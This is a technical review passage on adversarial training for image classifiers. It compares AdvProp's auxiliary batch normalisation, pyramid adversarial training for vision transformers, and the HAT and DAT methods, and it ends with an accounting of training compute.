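Xie and colleagues also tried to measure the mismatch between the two distributions. They ran the clean validation images through each finished AdvProp network twice, once with the main BN and once with the auxiliary. B0 scored 77.1% with the main BN and 73.7% with the auxiliary, a gap of 3.4 points. The gap shrank as the networks grew, to 1.9 points for B7 (85.2% and 83.3%). Since only the BN layers differ between the two runs, they take the gap as a measure of the mismatch. On this reading, large networks learn features that suit both kinds of image,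 which would explain why B7 barely needs a second set of BN layers.

The gap may have another explanation. With the auxiliary BN, B3 scores 78.6% on clean images, close to the 78.2% it reaches when trained on adversarial examples alone. The auxiliary BN may simply make the network robust to adversarial examples, with the usual loss of clean accuracy. The gap would then measure that loss, and would be weak evidence about whether the two kinds of image have different means and variances.

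### Separating the statistics from the scale and shift

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added the two components of the auxiliary BN one at a time in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*. They trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with mixed training and PGD-10. The table shows their results at ε = 8. Where a component has two versions, they tested the network with the version for clean images.

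| Components with two versions | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (one BN) | 88.06 | 49.75 |
| Mean and variance only | 89.22 | 49.48 |
| Scale and shift only | 94.74 | 0.10 |
| Both (main and auxiliary BN) | 94.91 | 0.32 |

Separate statistics add 1.2 points of clean accuracy, while a separate scale and shift adds 6.7, almost as much as a complete second BN. The difference is 0.17 points, or 17 of the 10,000 test images.

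The two middle rows are not equally informative, because a separate scale and shift for each group can compensate for shared statistics. In the earlier example with eight images, no single scale and shift could correct both groups, but a scale of 1.34 can correct both if the shift is +0.89 for the clean values and −0.89 for the adversarial ones. The 94.74% therefore does not refute the idea that shared statistics do harm, because the network could have learned to undo the harm.

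The 89.22% result is the stronger evidence, because that network has the correct mean and variance for each kind of image, as the two-distribution hypothesis requires, yet most of the loss remains. At ε = 16, separate statistics even lowered clean accuracy, from 93.70% with one ordinary BN to 86.35%.

Zhang and colleagues study robustness and don't include a network with standard training in their comparison. Elsewhere in the paper, they report 94.0% accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained on clean images. Accuracy is about 0.9 points higher than this with two BNs and about 6 points lower with one. The 95% confidence interval for an accuracy of 94% on 10,000 images is roughly ±0.5 points, so the loss is certain but the gain is less so.

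The experiment also differs from AdvProp in ways that could matter on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 is a far smaller dataset, the perturbations were at least twice as large as in most AdvProp training, and ResNet-18 is far smaller than the networks that gained most from AdvProp. The large EfficientNets showed no loss comparable to the 6 points lost here with one BN, so the experiment cannot explain a gain like B7's.

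### The same question on ImageNet

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, had already separated the effect of the BN statistics from that of the scale and shift on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 and ε = 4. With one shared BN, the network's accuracy under attack fell almost to zero by the end of training. With main and auxiliary BNs, it stayed above 34% when tested with the auxiliary BN. A network with shared statistics but a separate scale and shift matched this accuracy.

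Rebuffi and colleagues then replaced BN with layer normalisation and group normalisation, which compute a mean and variance within each image and so never mix the statistics of clean and adversarial images. These networks did not match the robustness of the one with two BNs until they also had a separate scale and shift for each kind of image, which suggests that mixed statistics did not cause the problem. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* had reported that group normalisation was enough by itself. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to that paper's weaker attack, which aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class.

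This evidence mainly concerns robustness. All the ResNet-50s with separate parameters also had high clean accuracy, but the comparison has no standard-training baseline, so it does not show whether a separate scale and shift reproduces AdvProp's 0.4-point gain.

One result on ImageNet favours the older explanation. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* reports that, after adversarial training at ε = 8, a ResNet-50 with BN reaches a clean accuracy of 59.28%, while a variant with no normalisation layers reaches 74.06%. Batch statistics seem to reduce clean accuracy considerably at that attack strength. But the variant also standardises its weights, so BN is not the only difference. Rebuffi and colleagues also note that removing BN reduces robustness to stronger attacks, and a less robust network may keep more clean accuracy for that reason alone. Removing the shared statistics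 did not produce a gain like AdvProp's, since the variant still scored 2.00 points below standard training.

### A flaw in the evidence for two distributions

*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* based its reported difference in statistics on a plot of running means and variances from the main and auxiliary BNs, for 20 randomly chosen features in a ResNet-152. The adversarial values were generally larger.

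Zhang and colleagues point out that the plot compares clean images with adversarial examples that have also been processed differently. By the time an image's features reach a given BN layer, they have usually passed through earlier BN layers, which apply one scale and shift to clean images and another to adversarial examples. Even the same image would therefore produce different statistics if it were processed both ways.

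They corrected for this on their own ResNet-18 by sending clean and adversarial images through the network with the same scale and shift. The means and variances for the two kinds of image were then almost the same. When they kept the images the same and changed the scale and shift, the means and variances differed greatly. They also measured the distance between the two sets of statistics, which was close to zero in every layer with the auxiliary scale and shift.

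A further test compared adversarial perturbations with random noise of the same size, ε = 16, on a network trained only on clean images. Noise lowered the network's accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, and the attack lowered it to zero. Yet the two shifted the batch means and variances by similar amounts, so an attack can evidently do far more damage than noise without shifting these statistics much more.

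Adversarial examples may still differ from clean images in other ways, since something about them makes the network fail. But a BN layer's statistics are only means and variances, so a difference that leaves these unchanged is no reason to keep separate statistics. Zhang and colleagues did not redo the original plot for ResNet-152 on ImageNet, where the true difference could be larger.

### Two tasks instead of two distributions

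Zhang and colleagues instead propose that mixed training gives one network two conflicting tasks, classifying clean images accurately and withstanding attacks, so the network needs some separate parameters for each.

Tsipras and colleagues construct a problem in which an accurate classifier relies on weak features that a robust classifier has to ignore. This suggests how a separate scale and shift could be enough. The main BN could give such features a large scale, while the auxiliary BN could set their scale near zero. Separate statistics cannot do this, because normalisation brings every feature to the same variance whether or not it is useful. This mechanism is an inference, and Zhang and colleagues do not test it directly.

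One experiment tested whether the parameters for each task have to be in the BN layers. It trained a network at ε = 16 with one ordinary BN throughout and two final classification layers, one for clean images and one for adversarial examples. The layer for clean images reached 91.43% clean accuracy and 2.21% under PGD-10, while the layer for adversarial examples reached 60.72% and 28.84%. The network divided the tasks much as it does with two BNs. But 91.43% is lower than the 93.70% of a network with one BN and one final layer, so dividing the tasks did not by itself improve clean accuracy.

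Forcing the tasks together, by contrast, lowers clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues added a loss that penalises different outputs for an image and its adversarial version, the one-BN network's clean accuracy fell from 93.70% to 68.86%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, rose from 0.48% to 23.60%. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* used a similar loss on ImageNet with separate BNs, which turned a 0.4-point gain in clean accuracy into a 0.5-point drop.

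The two-task hypothesis explains why separate parameters remove the loss of clean accuracy, but not why accuracy should rise above that of standard training. For that gain, the layers that both tasks share must learn something from adversarial examples that also helps with ordinary images.

### Separating a single token in a transformer

Rebuffi and colleagues found such a gain in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters and no BN. It cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and combines information across tokens over many layers. Before the first layer, it adds a classification token, a list of 768 learned numbers that is the same for every image.

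They trained this network with PGD-2 at ε = 4, duplicating one small component at a time so that each kind of image had its own version. They call these components adapters, a term for small task-specific parts of a shared network.

| Training | Component with two versions | Extra parameters | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 0 | 82.64 |
| Mixed | None | 0 | 82.37 |
| Mixed | Classification token | 768 | 83.56 |
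| Mixed | Scales and shifts of layer normalisation | 38,000 | 83.63 |
| Mixed | Position information | 151,000 | 83.65 |
| Mixed | Layer that turns patches into tokens | 591,000 | 83.51 |

Adding a second classification token turns a loss of 0.3 points into a gain of 0.9, and components with up to 770 times as many parameters do no better. The final classifier in this version of the network averages only the other tokens, so the classification token can affect the output only by influencing them. Rebuffi and colleagues say they have no theoretical explanation for why such a small change has such a large effect.

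The main gain they report is 1.12 points, to 83.76%, with a weight of 0.4 on the clean loss and 0.6 on the adversarial loss. They chose this ratio from a range of values using the same validation images they used to measure the gain, so the 0.92-point gain at equal weights is the more cautious estimate. Both gains are at least as large as AdvProp's best gain over a matched baseline, which is 0.9 points.

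The shared layers seem to have learned something useful. Rebuffi and colleagues retrained the whole network on five other image datasets, using only clean images. Average accuracy was about 88.3% when the network started from mixed training, whichever token they started with, and 87.35% when it started from standard training.

A separate token does not guarantee a gain. With two one-step attacks, the network scored 81.31% and 81.00%, more than a point below standard training, and had no robustness. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to neutralise the attack used in training while remaining vulnerable to others. The perturbations then no longer fool the network, so they stop being useful as difficult training examples. The network with no separate components also ended with no robustness, even though its attack took two steps. Separate parameters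 may help partly by preventing this failure.

A second set of normalisation layers is not always necessary. EfficientNet-B7 gained 0.6 points without one, and Rebuffi and colleagues list the same ViT-B/16 at 83.14% after pyramid adversarial training with every parameter shared.

### Split layers for ordinary augmentation

Merchant and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion without adversarial attacks, using an auxiliary BN for strongly augmented images. On CIFAR-10 (averaged over ten runs), a network trained with RandAugment scored 95.8%. Adding weakly augmented images with a shared BN raised this to 96.1%. Using separate BN statistics for the two kinds of image gave no further gain, but also separating the scale and shift parameters raised accuracy to 96.3%. On ImageNet, the full method raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.6% to 77.9%.

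These results help explain why purely clean images in the main BN had not improved accuracy. They lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1.6 points, and Merchant and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the network sees the same unaltered images repeatedly. Simple flips were enough to remove the drop, which fits that explanation.

The CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% when adversarial examples went through the auxiliary BN, as in AdvProp. It scored 94.7% when it trained on adversarial examples with one BN, and 94.9% with only flips, crops and masked patches. The second set of layers helped, but the result was still below that of RandAugment alone.

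### The finished network is not robust to attacks

After AdvProp training, the network keeps only its main BN. In Zhang and colleagues' test, such a network had almost no adversarial robustness, classifying 0.32% of images correctly under PGD-10 at ε = 8. With its auxiliary BN, the same network classified 51.33% correctly. On ImageNet, under a 40-step attack at ε = 4, ViT-B/16 classified 0.01% of images correctly with the clean token and 49.87% with the adversarial token. Xie and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack for their AdvProp networks.

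Robustness again depends on the scale and shift. When Zhang and colleagues kept the auxiliary scale and shift but recalculated the statistics from clean images, accuracy under PGD-10 was 51.75%, as high as before the change. With the main scale and shift, accuracy was zero, even with statistics from adversarial examples. Discarding the auxiliary BN therefore removes the defence, even though the shared layers were trained on adversarial examples throughout.

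Keeping both sets would not solve the problem because, as *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* notes, it is not known whether an incoming image has been attacked. Using the defended version for every image would lose more accuracy than mixed training gained. The ViT-B/16 scores 83.76% on clean images with its clean token but 78.25% with its adversarial token, which is 4.4 points below standard training.

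## Training a vision transformer with perturbations at several scales

AdvProp duplicates batch normalisation (BN) layers, but a standard vision transformer has none. It uses layer normalisation, which never mixes the statistics of clean images and adversarial examples. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022) applied AdvProp to a ViT-B/16 with only layer normalisation in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, and clean accuracy fell from 79.91% to 79.54%. Rebuffi and colleagues lost a similar 0.3 points with mixed training until they gave the network a second classification token.

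Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2021), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, used the same parameters for clean and adversarial images. They changed the shape of the perturbation, the attack's target label, and how the network randomly drops units during training. They called this method PyramidAT and compared it with PixelAT. PixelAT shares the last two changes but perturbs each pixel separately, using AdvProp's usual settings (five steps of size 1, ε = 4).

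### Perturbing squares as well as pixels

A pixel attack is so flexible that, if allowed large changes, it can wipe out the object in the photograph, and training on such images may harm the network. Ordinary augmentation can alter pixel values far more without this problem. Brightening a photograph, for example, changes every value, but the object stays recognisable because all the values move together. Herrmann and colleagues wanted an attack that combines small, flexible changes with large, structured ones.

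PyramidAT therefore divides the image into squares at three scales, with sides of 32, 16 and 1 pixels, and gives each square one adjustable value per colour channel. The adversarial example is

$$x^{a} = C\Big(\tilde{x} + \sum_{s\,\in\,\{32,\,16,\,1\}} m_s\, C_{\varepsilon}(\delta_s)\Big)$$

where x̃ is the training image after ordinary augmentation, δ_s holds the values for the squares of side s, and m_s is a fixed multiplier for that scale. The inner clipping function C_ε keeps each value in δ_s between −ε and ε, with ε = 6 on the scale of 255. The outer function C keeps the finished image within the normal range. Because the multiplier acts after the inner clipping, the largest change at each scale is m_s times 6.

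| Side of square (pixels) | Squares in a 224-pixel image | Multiplier | Largest change (out of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 49 | 20 | 120 |
| 16 | 196 | 10 | 60 |
| 1 | 50,176 | 1 | 6 |

The three changes add up, so a pixel value could in principle move by up to 186. The ε of 6 here is not comparable with the ε of 4 in AdvProp or PixelAT, where no value can move by more than 4.

As a hypothetical example of how the scales combine, suppose pixels A and B lie in the same 16-pixel square, and pixel C lies outside that square but in the same 32-pixel square.

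| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 100 | 104 | 180 |
| Change at scale 32 (20 × 2) | +40 | +40 | +40 |
| Change at scale 16 (10 × −3, or 10 × 5 for C) | −30 | −30 | +50 |
| Change at scale 1 | +5 | −6 | +2 |
| Sum | 115 | 108 | 272 |
| After clipping to 0–255 | 115 | 108 | 255 |

A and B both shift by the same coarse amounts, so only the pixel-level changes alter the difference between them. That difference can change by at most 12, unless a value reaches 0 or 255. Edges, stripes and other fine detail inside a square therefore mostly survive, even when the square becomes much lighter or takes on a different tint. This lets the attack make large changes at the coarse scales. Chiang, Zhou and colleagues later re-ran the method on the smaller ViT-S/16. In *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023), they add that the larger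 multipliers also let the coarse levels change faster than the fine one.

The attack finds all three sets of values by projected gradient descent. The gradient for a 32-pixel square is 20 times the sum of the gradients of the 1,024 pixel values it controls. These mostly cancel if about half are positive and half negative, so a coarse value has a large gradient only when brightening or darkening the whole square would help the attack. The 16-pixel squares coincide with the patches that ViT-B/16 turns into tokens, so at that scale the attack shifts the colour of each patch uniformly.

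### Aiming at a random label

The attacks in AdvProp raise the loss for the correct label. Herrmann and colleagues found that this caused severe label leaking in vision transformers. Kurakin and colleagues had seen it in a convolutional network, where it disappeared when the attack took several steps. PixelAT and PyramidAT also take several steps, so transformers may be more prone to label leaking.

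To prevent label leaking, the attack picks a random class for each image and perturbs the image to lower the loss for that class. Because the choice doesn't depend on the correct label, the network cannot infer the correct label from the perturbation. The training loss on the adversarial example still uses the correct label.

The attack no longer searches for the worst version of the image, which the usual objective requires, so a network trained this way may withstand fewer attacks. This matters little here because Herrmann and colleagues state that they are not concerned with adversarial robustness.

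### Dropping the same units for both versions of an image

Vision transformers overfit easily, so the usual training recipe combines data augmentation with dropout and stochastic depth. At each training step, dropout sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero, and stochastic depth skips randomly chosen layers. Herrmann and colleagues used a probability of 0.1 for each. Both methods apply only during training, and the whole network classifies every image afterwards.

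Adversarial training usually turns off dropout and stochastic depth while it computes the attack. If they stay off when the network trains on the adversarial examples, clean images update a random part of the network at each step, while adversarial examples update all of it. The full network classifies test images, so the updates from adversarial examples match test conditions more closely. Herrmann and colleagues argue that this improves accuracy on adversarial examples but lowers clean accuracy.

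Their remedy, matched Dropout, draws one random configuration M for each image and uses it three times: to compute the attack, to process the clean image, and to process the adversarial example. The same units and layers are missing each time. The objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(M(\theta), \tilde{x}, y) + \lambda\, L(M(\theta), x^{a}, y) + f(\theta)\Big]$$

where λ is the weight of the adversarial loss and f is a penalty on the network's weights. Apart from M and the way the attack produces xᵃ, this is the mixed training that lowered accuracy on ImageNet in 2016.

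### Clean accuracy on ViT-B/16

In the main experiments, Herrmann and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with RandAugment at 224 pixels, then fine-tuned each network (trained it a little further) on clean images 384 pixels wide. They also trained networks with random noise that had the same structure as the two attacks. Gains are measured in points relative to standard training.

| | 224 pixels (%) | Gain | 384 pixels (%) | Gain |
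|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.92 | | 81.44 | |
| Random pixel noise | 79.72 | −0.20 | 81.32 | −0.12 |
| Random pyramid noise | 80.06 | +0.14 | 81.42 | −0.02 |
| PixelAT | 80.42 | +0.50 | 82.24 | +0.80 |
| PyramidAT | 81.71 | +1.79 | 83.26 | +1.82 |

The 1.82-point gain reported in the paper's abstract matches the 384-pixel networks, while the gain at 224 pixels is 1.79 points. The difference is 15 images out of 50,000, but most later papers compare networks at 224 pixels, where the relevant accuracy is 81.71%.

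PyramidAT's gain is about twice the largest that AdvProp achieved over a matched baseline. It corresponds to roughly 900 more validation images classified correctly, which is too many for sampling error to explain. The baseline is also reasonable for its time, since its augmentation and regularisation add 7.1 points to the 72.82% accuracy of a plain ViT-B/16.

The random-noise rows provide a comparison between adversarial examples and noise that was missing from the evidence for AdvProp. Here noise has almost no effect on clean accuracy, with or without a pyramid structure, so nearly all of the gain must come from the direction of the perturbation, which is determined by the network's gradient.

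The gain also survives fine-tuning on clean images, so this last phase does not seem to overwrite what the network learned from adversarial examples.

### Accuracy without Dropout in the adversarial branch

The gain depends on matched Dropout. Herrmann and colleagues repeated the training with both methods without Dropout for the adversarial examples.

| | Standard training | PixelAT, matched | PixelAT, without | PyramidAT, matched | PyramidAT, without |
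|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (%) | 79.92 | 80.42 | 79.35 | 81.71 | 79.43 |
| ImageNet-A (%) | 17.48 | 19.15 | 15.27 | 22.99 | 14.13 |
| ImageNet-C (mCE) | 52.46 | 47.68 | 51.45 | 44.99 | 54.70 |
| ImageNet-R (%) | 38.24 | 45.39 | 47.83 | 47.66 | 52.34 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (%) | 29.08 | 34.40 | 35.77 | 36.77 | 40.25 |

PyramidAT loses 2.28 points of clean accuracy and ends 0.49 points below standard training, so the usual drop in accuracy on ordinary photographs from adversarial training returns. Accuracy on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C also falls, but accuracy on drawings and other renditions rises well above that of the matched version.

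The pattern resembles the drop in clean accuracy when an AdvProp network uses its auxiliary BN, which has processed only adversarial examples. Without Dropout in the adversarial branch, clean images always pass through a thinned network during training, so the complete network trains only on adversarial examples but has to classify clean images at test time. This parallel is an inference from the two sets of results, but it would explain why AdvProp gains by separating the two kinds of image while PyramidAT gains by treating them alike. Both methods classify clean test images with the version of the network that trained on clean images.

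The comparison includes no run in which both branches use Dropout with different random choices, so it does not show whether the same units must be dropped for both versions of an image or whether using Dropout in each branch would be enough.

### Which scales produce the gain

Herrmann and colleagues also varied the levels of the pyramid. The "patch" attack uses only the 16-pixel squares, and the two-level pyramid combines them with single pixels.

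| | Pixel | Patch | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (%) | 80.42 | 81.20 | 81.65 | 81.71 | 81.66 |
| ImageNet-A (%) | 19.15 | 21.33 | 22.79 | 22.99 | 23.21 |
| ImageNet-C (mCE) | 47.68 | 50.30 | 45.27 | 44.99 | 45.29 |
| ImageNet-R (%) | 45.39 | 42.87 | 47.00 | 47.66 | 47.68 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (%) | 34.40 | 33.75 | 36.71 | 36.77 | 37.41 |

The patch attack alone gains 1.28 points over standard training, and the pixel attack alone gains 0.50. Together they gain 1.73, almost the sum of the two, so the network seems to learn different things from each. The third level adds 0.06 points, or 30 images, and the fourth lowers accuracy by 0.05, but differences that small could easily be chance. Two levels give practically all of the gain in clean accuracy, so the choice of three is not critical.

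A larger pixel attack does not replace the coarse levels. When Herrmann and colleagues strengthened the pixel attack, accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNet-C began to fall past a certain strength, while PyramidAT did best with perturbations that were much larger overall.

### Gains on shifted test sets

The next table gives results at 224 pixels for the related test sets, including ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects against varied backgrounds, at unusual rotations and from many viewpoints. Figures are accuracies in per cent, except for ImageNet-C.

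| | Standard training | PixelAT | PyramidAT | Change with PyramidAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ReaL | 85.14 | 85.78 | 86.82 | +1.68 |
| ImageNetV2 | 67.49 | 68.78 | 70.82 | +3.33 |
| ImageNet-A | 17.48 | 19.15 | 22.99 | +5.51 |
| ObjectNet | 29.30 | 30.11 | 32.92 | +3.62 |
| ImageNet-R | 38.24 | 45.39 | 47.66 | +9.42 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 29.08 | 34.40 | 36.77 | +7.69 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 11.02 | 18.28 | 19.14 | +8.12 |
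| ImageNet-C (mCE) | 52.46 | 47.68 | 44.99 | −7.47 |

The larger gain on ImageNetV2's new photographs suggests that the clean gain does not come from fitting the method's settings to the validation set.

PixelAT alone achieves about 90% of PyramidAT's improvement on Stylized-ImageNet, three quarters of it on ImageNet-R and 70% on ImageNet-Sketch. On the sets of real photographs (ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet), it achieves between a fifth and two fifths. Small pixel-level perturbations apparently produce most of the improvement where texture is missing or misleading, while the coarse squares matter more for photographs. Consistent with this, the patch attack beat the pixel attack on ImageNet and ImageNet-A but did worse on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

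According to the abstract, the robustness gains range from 1.76 to 15.68 points. The lower figure is the gain on ImageNet-ReaL at 384 pixels. The upper figure equals the difference on ImageNet-R between the ordinary 224-pixel baseline, which scores 38.24%, and a network that scores 53.92% with preprocessing, fine-tuning and Dropout settings chosen for that test set. Part of the 15.68 points therefore comes from the tuning. When both networks use the same set-up, the gain on ImageNet-R is 9.42 points at 224 pixels and 8.53 at 384.

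Herrmann and colleagues think that PyramidAT makes the network rely more on shape and less on texture. They mapped the network's attention, the weights with which a transformer combines its tokens. With PixelAT, the attention concentrates tightly on the region identified as the object, and sometimes misses part of the object. PyramidAT spreads the attention more evenly, including over the background, which often helps to identify an object in an ordinary photograph. The maps make the explanation plausible, but they cannot show that the wider attention causes the higher accuracy.

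### Small networks and other architectures

Kurakin and colleagues suspected that adversarial training helps only networks with spare capacity. ViT-Ti/16, a tiny transformer with about 5.7 million parameters, provides a test of this. Herrmann and colleagues trained it with RandAugment at two magnitudes, 0.1 and 0.4, and also tried three larger networks of other designs. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent.

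| | Standard training | PixelAT | PyramidAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti/16, weaker augmentation | 63.58 | 64.66 | 65.49 |
| ViT-Ti/16, stronger augmentation | 64.27 | 62.78 | 65.61 |
| MLP-Mixer | 78.27 | 77.17 | 79.29 |
| Discrete ViT | 79.88 | 80.08 | 80.43 |

For the tiny network, PixelAT gains 1.08 points with the weaker augmentation and loses 1.49 with the stronger. Random distortion and adversarial perturbation both make the training images harder, and a small network seems able to handle only a limited amount of the two combined. In the fairest comparison, where each method uses the augmentation that suits it best, PixelAT beats standard training by 0.39 points (64.66% against 64.27%). Herrmann and colleagues advise choosing the augmentation for adversarial training separately.

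PyramidAT helped at both magnitudes and led by 1.34 points in that comparison. A model evidently does not need spare capacity to gain from this kind of perturbation. However, PixelAT did slightly better on some of the shifted sets. With the weaker augmentation, it scored 32.52% on ImageNet-R, compared with 29.18% for PyramidAT.

MLP-Mixer also cuts images into patches but combines them through fully connected layers instead of attention. PixelAT lowered its accuracy by 1.10 points, much as pixel perturbations had lowered the accuracy of convolutional networks. PyramidAT raised it by 1.02 points and also improved accuracy on every shifted test set. The remaining network, ResNet-50, has BN, so Herrmann and colleagues gave it AdvProp's two sets of BN layers, and both attacks raised its accuracy.

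The gain is smallest for Discrete ViT, a transformer from *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (2021). Its input includes both pixels and codes from a VQGAN, an image generator that represents each part of an image by the closest entry in a fixed, learned codebook. Adding the codes raised accuracy from 78.73% to 79.48% in that paper. In the runs by Herrmann and colleagues, however, Discrete ViT was no better than the ordinary ViT-B/16 before adversarial training, and 1.28 points worse after PyramidAT. A small perturbation may often leave the nearest code unchanged, so that the attack affects only the pixel input, but the experiments do not test this.

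### Pre-training on ImageNet-21K

Regularisation should matter less with more training data. Results on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, can test this. Herrmann and colleagues pre-trained ViT-B/16 on it with each method, then fine-tuned the network on clean ImageNet images 512 pixels wide. Clean accuracy was 84.42% with standard pre-training, 84.82% with PixelAT and 85.35% with PyramidAT.

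PyramidAT's gain of 0.93 points is about half the 1.82 it achieved at 384 pixels without the extra data. Some shrinkage is expected as accuracy rises, because fewer errors remain to be corrected, but PyramidAT also removes a smaller share of the errors, about 6% with the extra data compared with 10% without it. The two comparisons differ in resolution as well as data, so these figures are only a rough guide. They are consistent with the finding of Tsipras and colleagues that adversarial examples help less as the training set grows.

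Perturbations during pre-training alone still produced large improvements on the shifted test sets. Accuracy rose from 55.77% to 62.44% on ImageNet-A and from 36.79% to 43.95% on ImageNet-Sketch, and mCE on ImageNet-C fell from 46.69 to 40.85.

### High-frequency perturbations

In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022) raised accuracy without coarse squares. They first compared ViT-B/16 with ResNet-50 on images filtered to keep only low frequencies, which are gradual changes across large areas, or only high frequencies, which are edges and fine texture. The transformer was more accurate than the ResNet on complete photographs (82.0% against 79.8%) and on low-frequency images, but less accurate on high-frequency images. They concluded that transformers make poor use of fine detail, and that perturbing this detail during training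 might correct the weakness.

ViT-B/16 trained on clean and adversarial images for 200 epochs, then on clean images alone for the last 100. The attack took three steps with ε = 2. A filter restricted the perturbation to one frequency range.

| Perturbation | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 82.0 |
| Low frequencies only | 81.9 |
| High frequencies only | 83.0 |
| All frequencies | 83.2 |

The final method, HAT, uses all frequencies and gains 1.2 points. Its name refers to high frequencies, where adversarial perturbations are more concentrated than natural images even without a filter. HAT is thus close to ordinary mixed training with a weak pixel attack, plus a small penalty for classifying the clean and perturbed images differently. Accuracy stayed between 83.0% and 83.2% for every ε from 1 to 5.

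This low-frequency result does not show that large coarse changes are useless. Coarse perturbations contribute most of the clean gain in PyramidAT, where the 16-pixel squares can change by 60 out of 255. Bai and colleagues capped low-frequency changes at 2, an almost invisible shift in brightness. The squares in PyramidAT also have sharp edges, which contain high frequencies.

PyramidAT improves more over its baseline than HAT does over its own, although Bai and colleagues present HAT as the better method. They list HAT at 83.2% and PyramidAT at 81.7%, but HAT's baseline, at 82.0%, is higher than PyramidAT's result.

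HAT helps stronger networks less. It raised accuracy by 1.1 points for a tiny ViT, 0.5 for Swin-B (a transformer that processes images at several resolutions) and 0.2 for VOLO-D5, which rose from 87.1% to 87.3% at 512 pixels. When ViT-B/16 was trained on only an eighth of the ImageNet training photographs, HAT raised its accuracy by 7.1 points. Bai and colleagues suggest that a small training set worsens the transformer's weakness with fine detail, but the result would fit equally well if adversarial examples mainly reduce overfitting.

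### Discrete adversarial training

Mao and colleagues looked for perturbations that resemble real variation between images. They took the idea from language processing, where adversarial training can raise accuracy. An altered sentence is still made of ordinary characters and words and may look like a typing error, whereas altered pixels usually don't look like anything a camera would record.

Their method, discrete adversarial training (DAT), uses a VQGAN to give images a similar vocabulary. The VQGAN encodes a training image as entries from its codebook and reconstructs the image from them. DAT then computes the gradient of the classifier's loss on the reconstruction and adds it, scaled by a small factor (0.1 by default), to the original image. When the VQGAN encodes this altered image, some of the codes change, and the decoder turns them into plausible image content instead of pixel noise.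 The classifier trains on the decoded image. DAT sets no limit ε on how far a pixel value may move.

On ViT-B/16, DAT raised clean accuracy from 79.91% to 81.46% and ImageNet-A accuracy from 19.03% to 30.15%, the latter a much bigger improvement than PyramidAT's. Unlike the other methods here, the published procedure has no separate loss for clean images, so DAT improved clean accuracy with a form of adversarial-only training.

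Mao and colleagues explain this by the similarity of their adversarial examples to clean images. In a ResNet-50, the batch means and variances for these examples correlated more closely with those for clean images than the ones for pixel attacks did. This explanation relies on the two-distribution account of BN, which has its own problems. It also cannot apply directly to ViT-B/16, which gained the most and has no BN.

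It is also unclear how much of the gain in clean accuracy depends on the attack. When Mao and colleagues set the gradient multiple to zero, so that the networks trained on unperturbed VQGAN reconstructions, clean accuracy was high and robustness was at its lowest. Raising the multiple improved robustness and eventually lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy, though ViT-B/16 was much less sensitive. The reconstructions may be a useful augmentation on their own.

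Mao and colleagues also applied DAT while fine-tuning ViT-Huge, a far larger transformer that had first learned to fill in missing parts of images. Its accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet rose from 26.36% to 32.77%, but its clean accuracy rose only from 86.90% to 87.02%, a difference of 60 images.

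## Counting the training cost and comparing at equal compute

Training networks on adversarial examples took several times as much computation as training their baselines. Some of the gain in accuracy might come from that extra computation, and a developer might achieve more by using the same computation differently.

### The cost of one epoch

Take one forward and backward pass for one image as the unit of cost, and let N be the number of training images. An epoch of standard training costs N. An epoch of mixed training with a K-step attack includes the same N passes for the clean images, another K × N passes to build the adversarial examples, and a final N passes to train on them:

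$$\text{cost} = N + KN + N = (K+2)N$$

With the usual five attack steps, AdvProp, PixelAT and PyramidAT all require 7N compute. Five-sevenths of that compute goes into the attack, so AdvProp makes no more parameter updates than standard training with the same batches and number of epochs.

AdvProp's training compute rises with the perturbation size ε, because Xie and colleagues used more attack steps for larger ε. Training takes 3N at ε = 1, 5N at ε = 2, 6N at ε = 3 and 7N at ε = 4, and the seven-step attack behind EfficientNet-B7's best result takes 9N. B7 gained 0.5 points at 3N and 0.7 points at 7N, so the extra 0.2 points required more than twice the compute. By the same formula, the two-step training that Rebuffi and colleagues applied to ViT-B/16 takes 4N.

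The formula assumes that every pass takes the same amount of compute. An attack needs the gradient for the pixels only, so its passes should take somewhat less compute than training passes, which also compute a gradient for every parameter. This difference does not appear in the training times that Chiang and colleagues measured for ViT-S/16 with pyramid attacks on eight Nvidia A100 processors.

| Attack steps | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
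|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (hours) | 12.7 | 36.5 | 49.3 | 61.8 | 75.4 | 88.9 |
| Multiple of standard training | 1 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| Multiple according to the formula | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Each additional step took about 13 hours, slightly longer than an entire run of standard training. (Universal pyramid training, their cheaper variant with one perturbation for the whole dataset, took 26.6 hours.)

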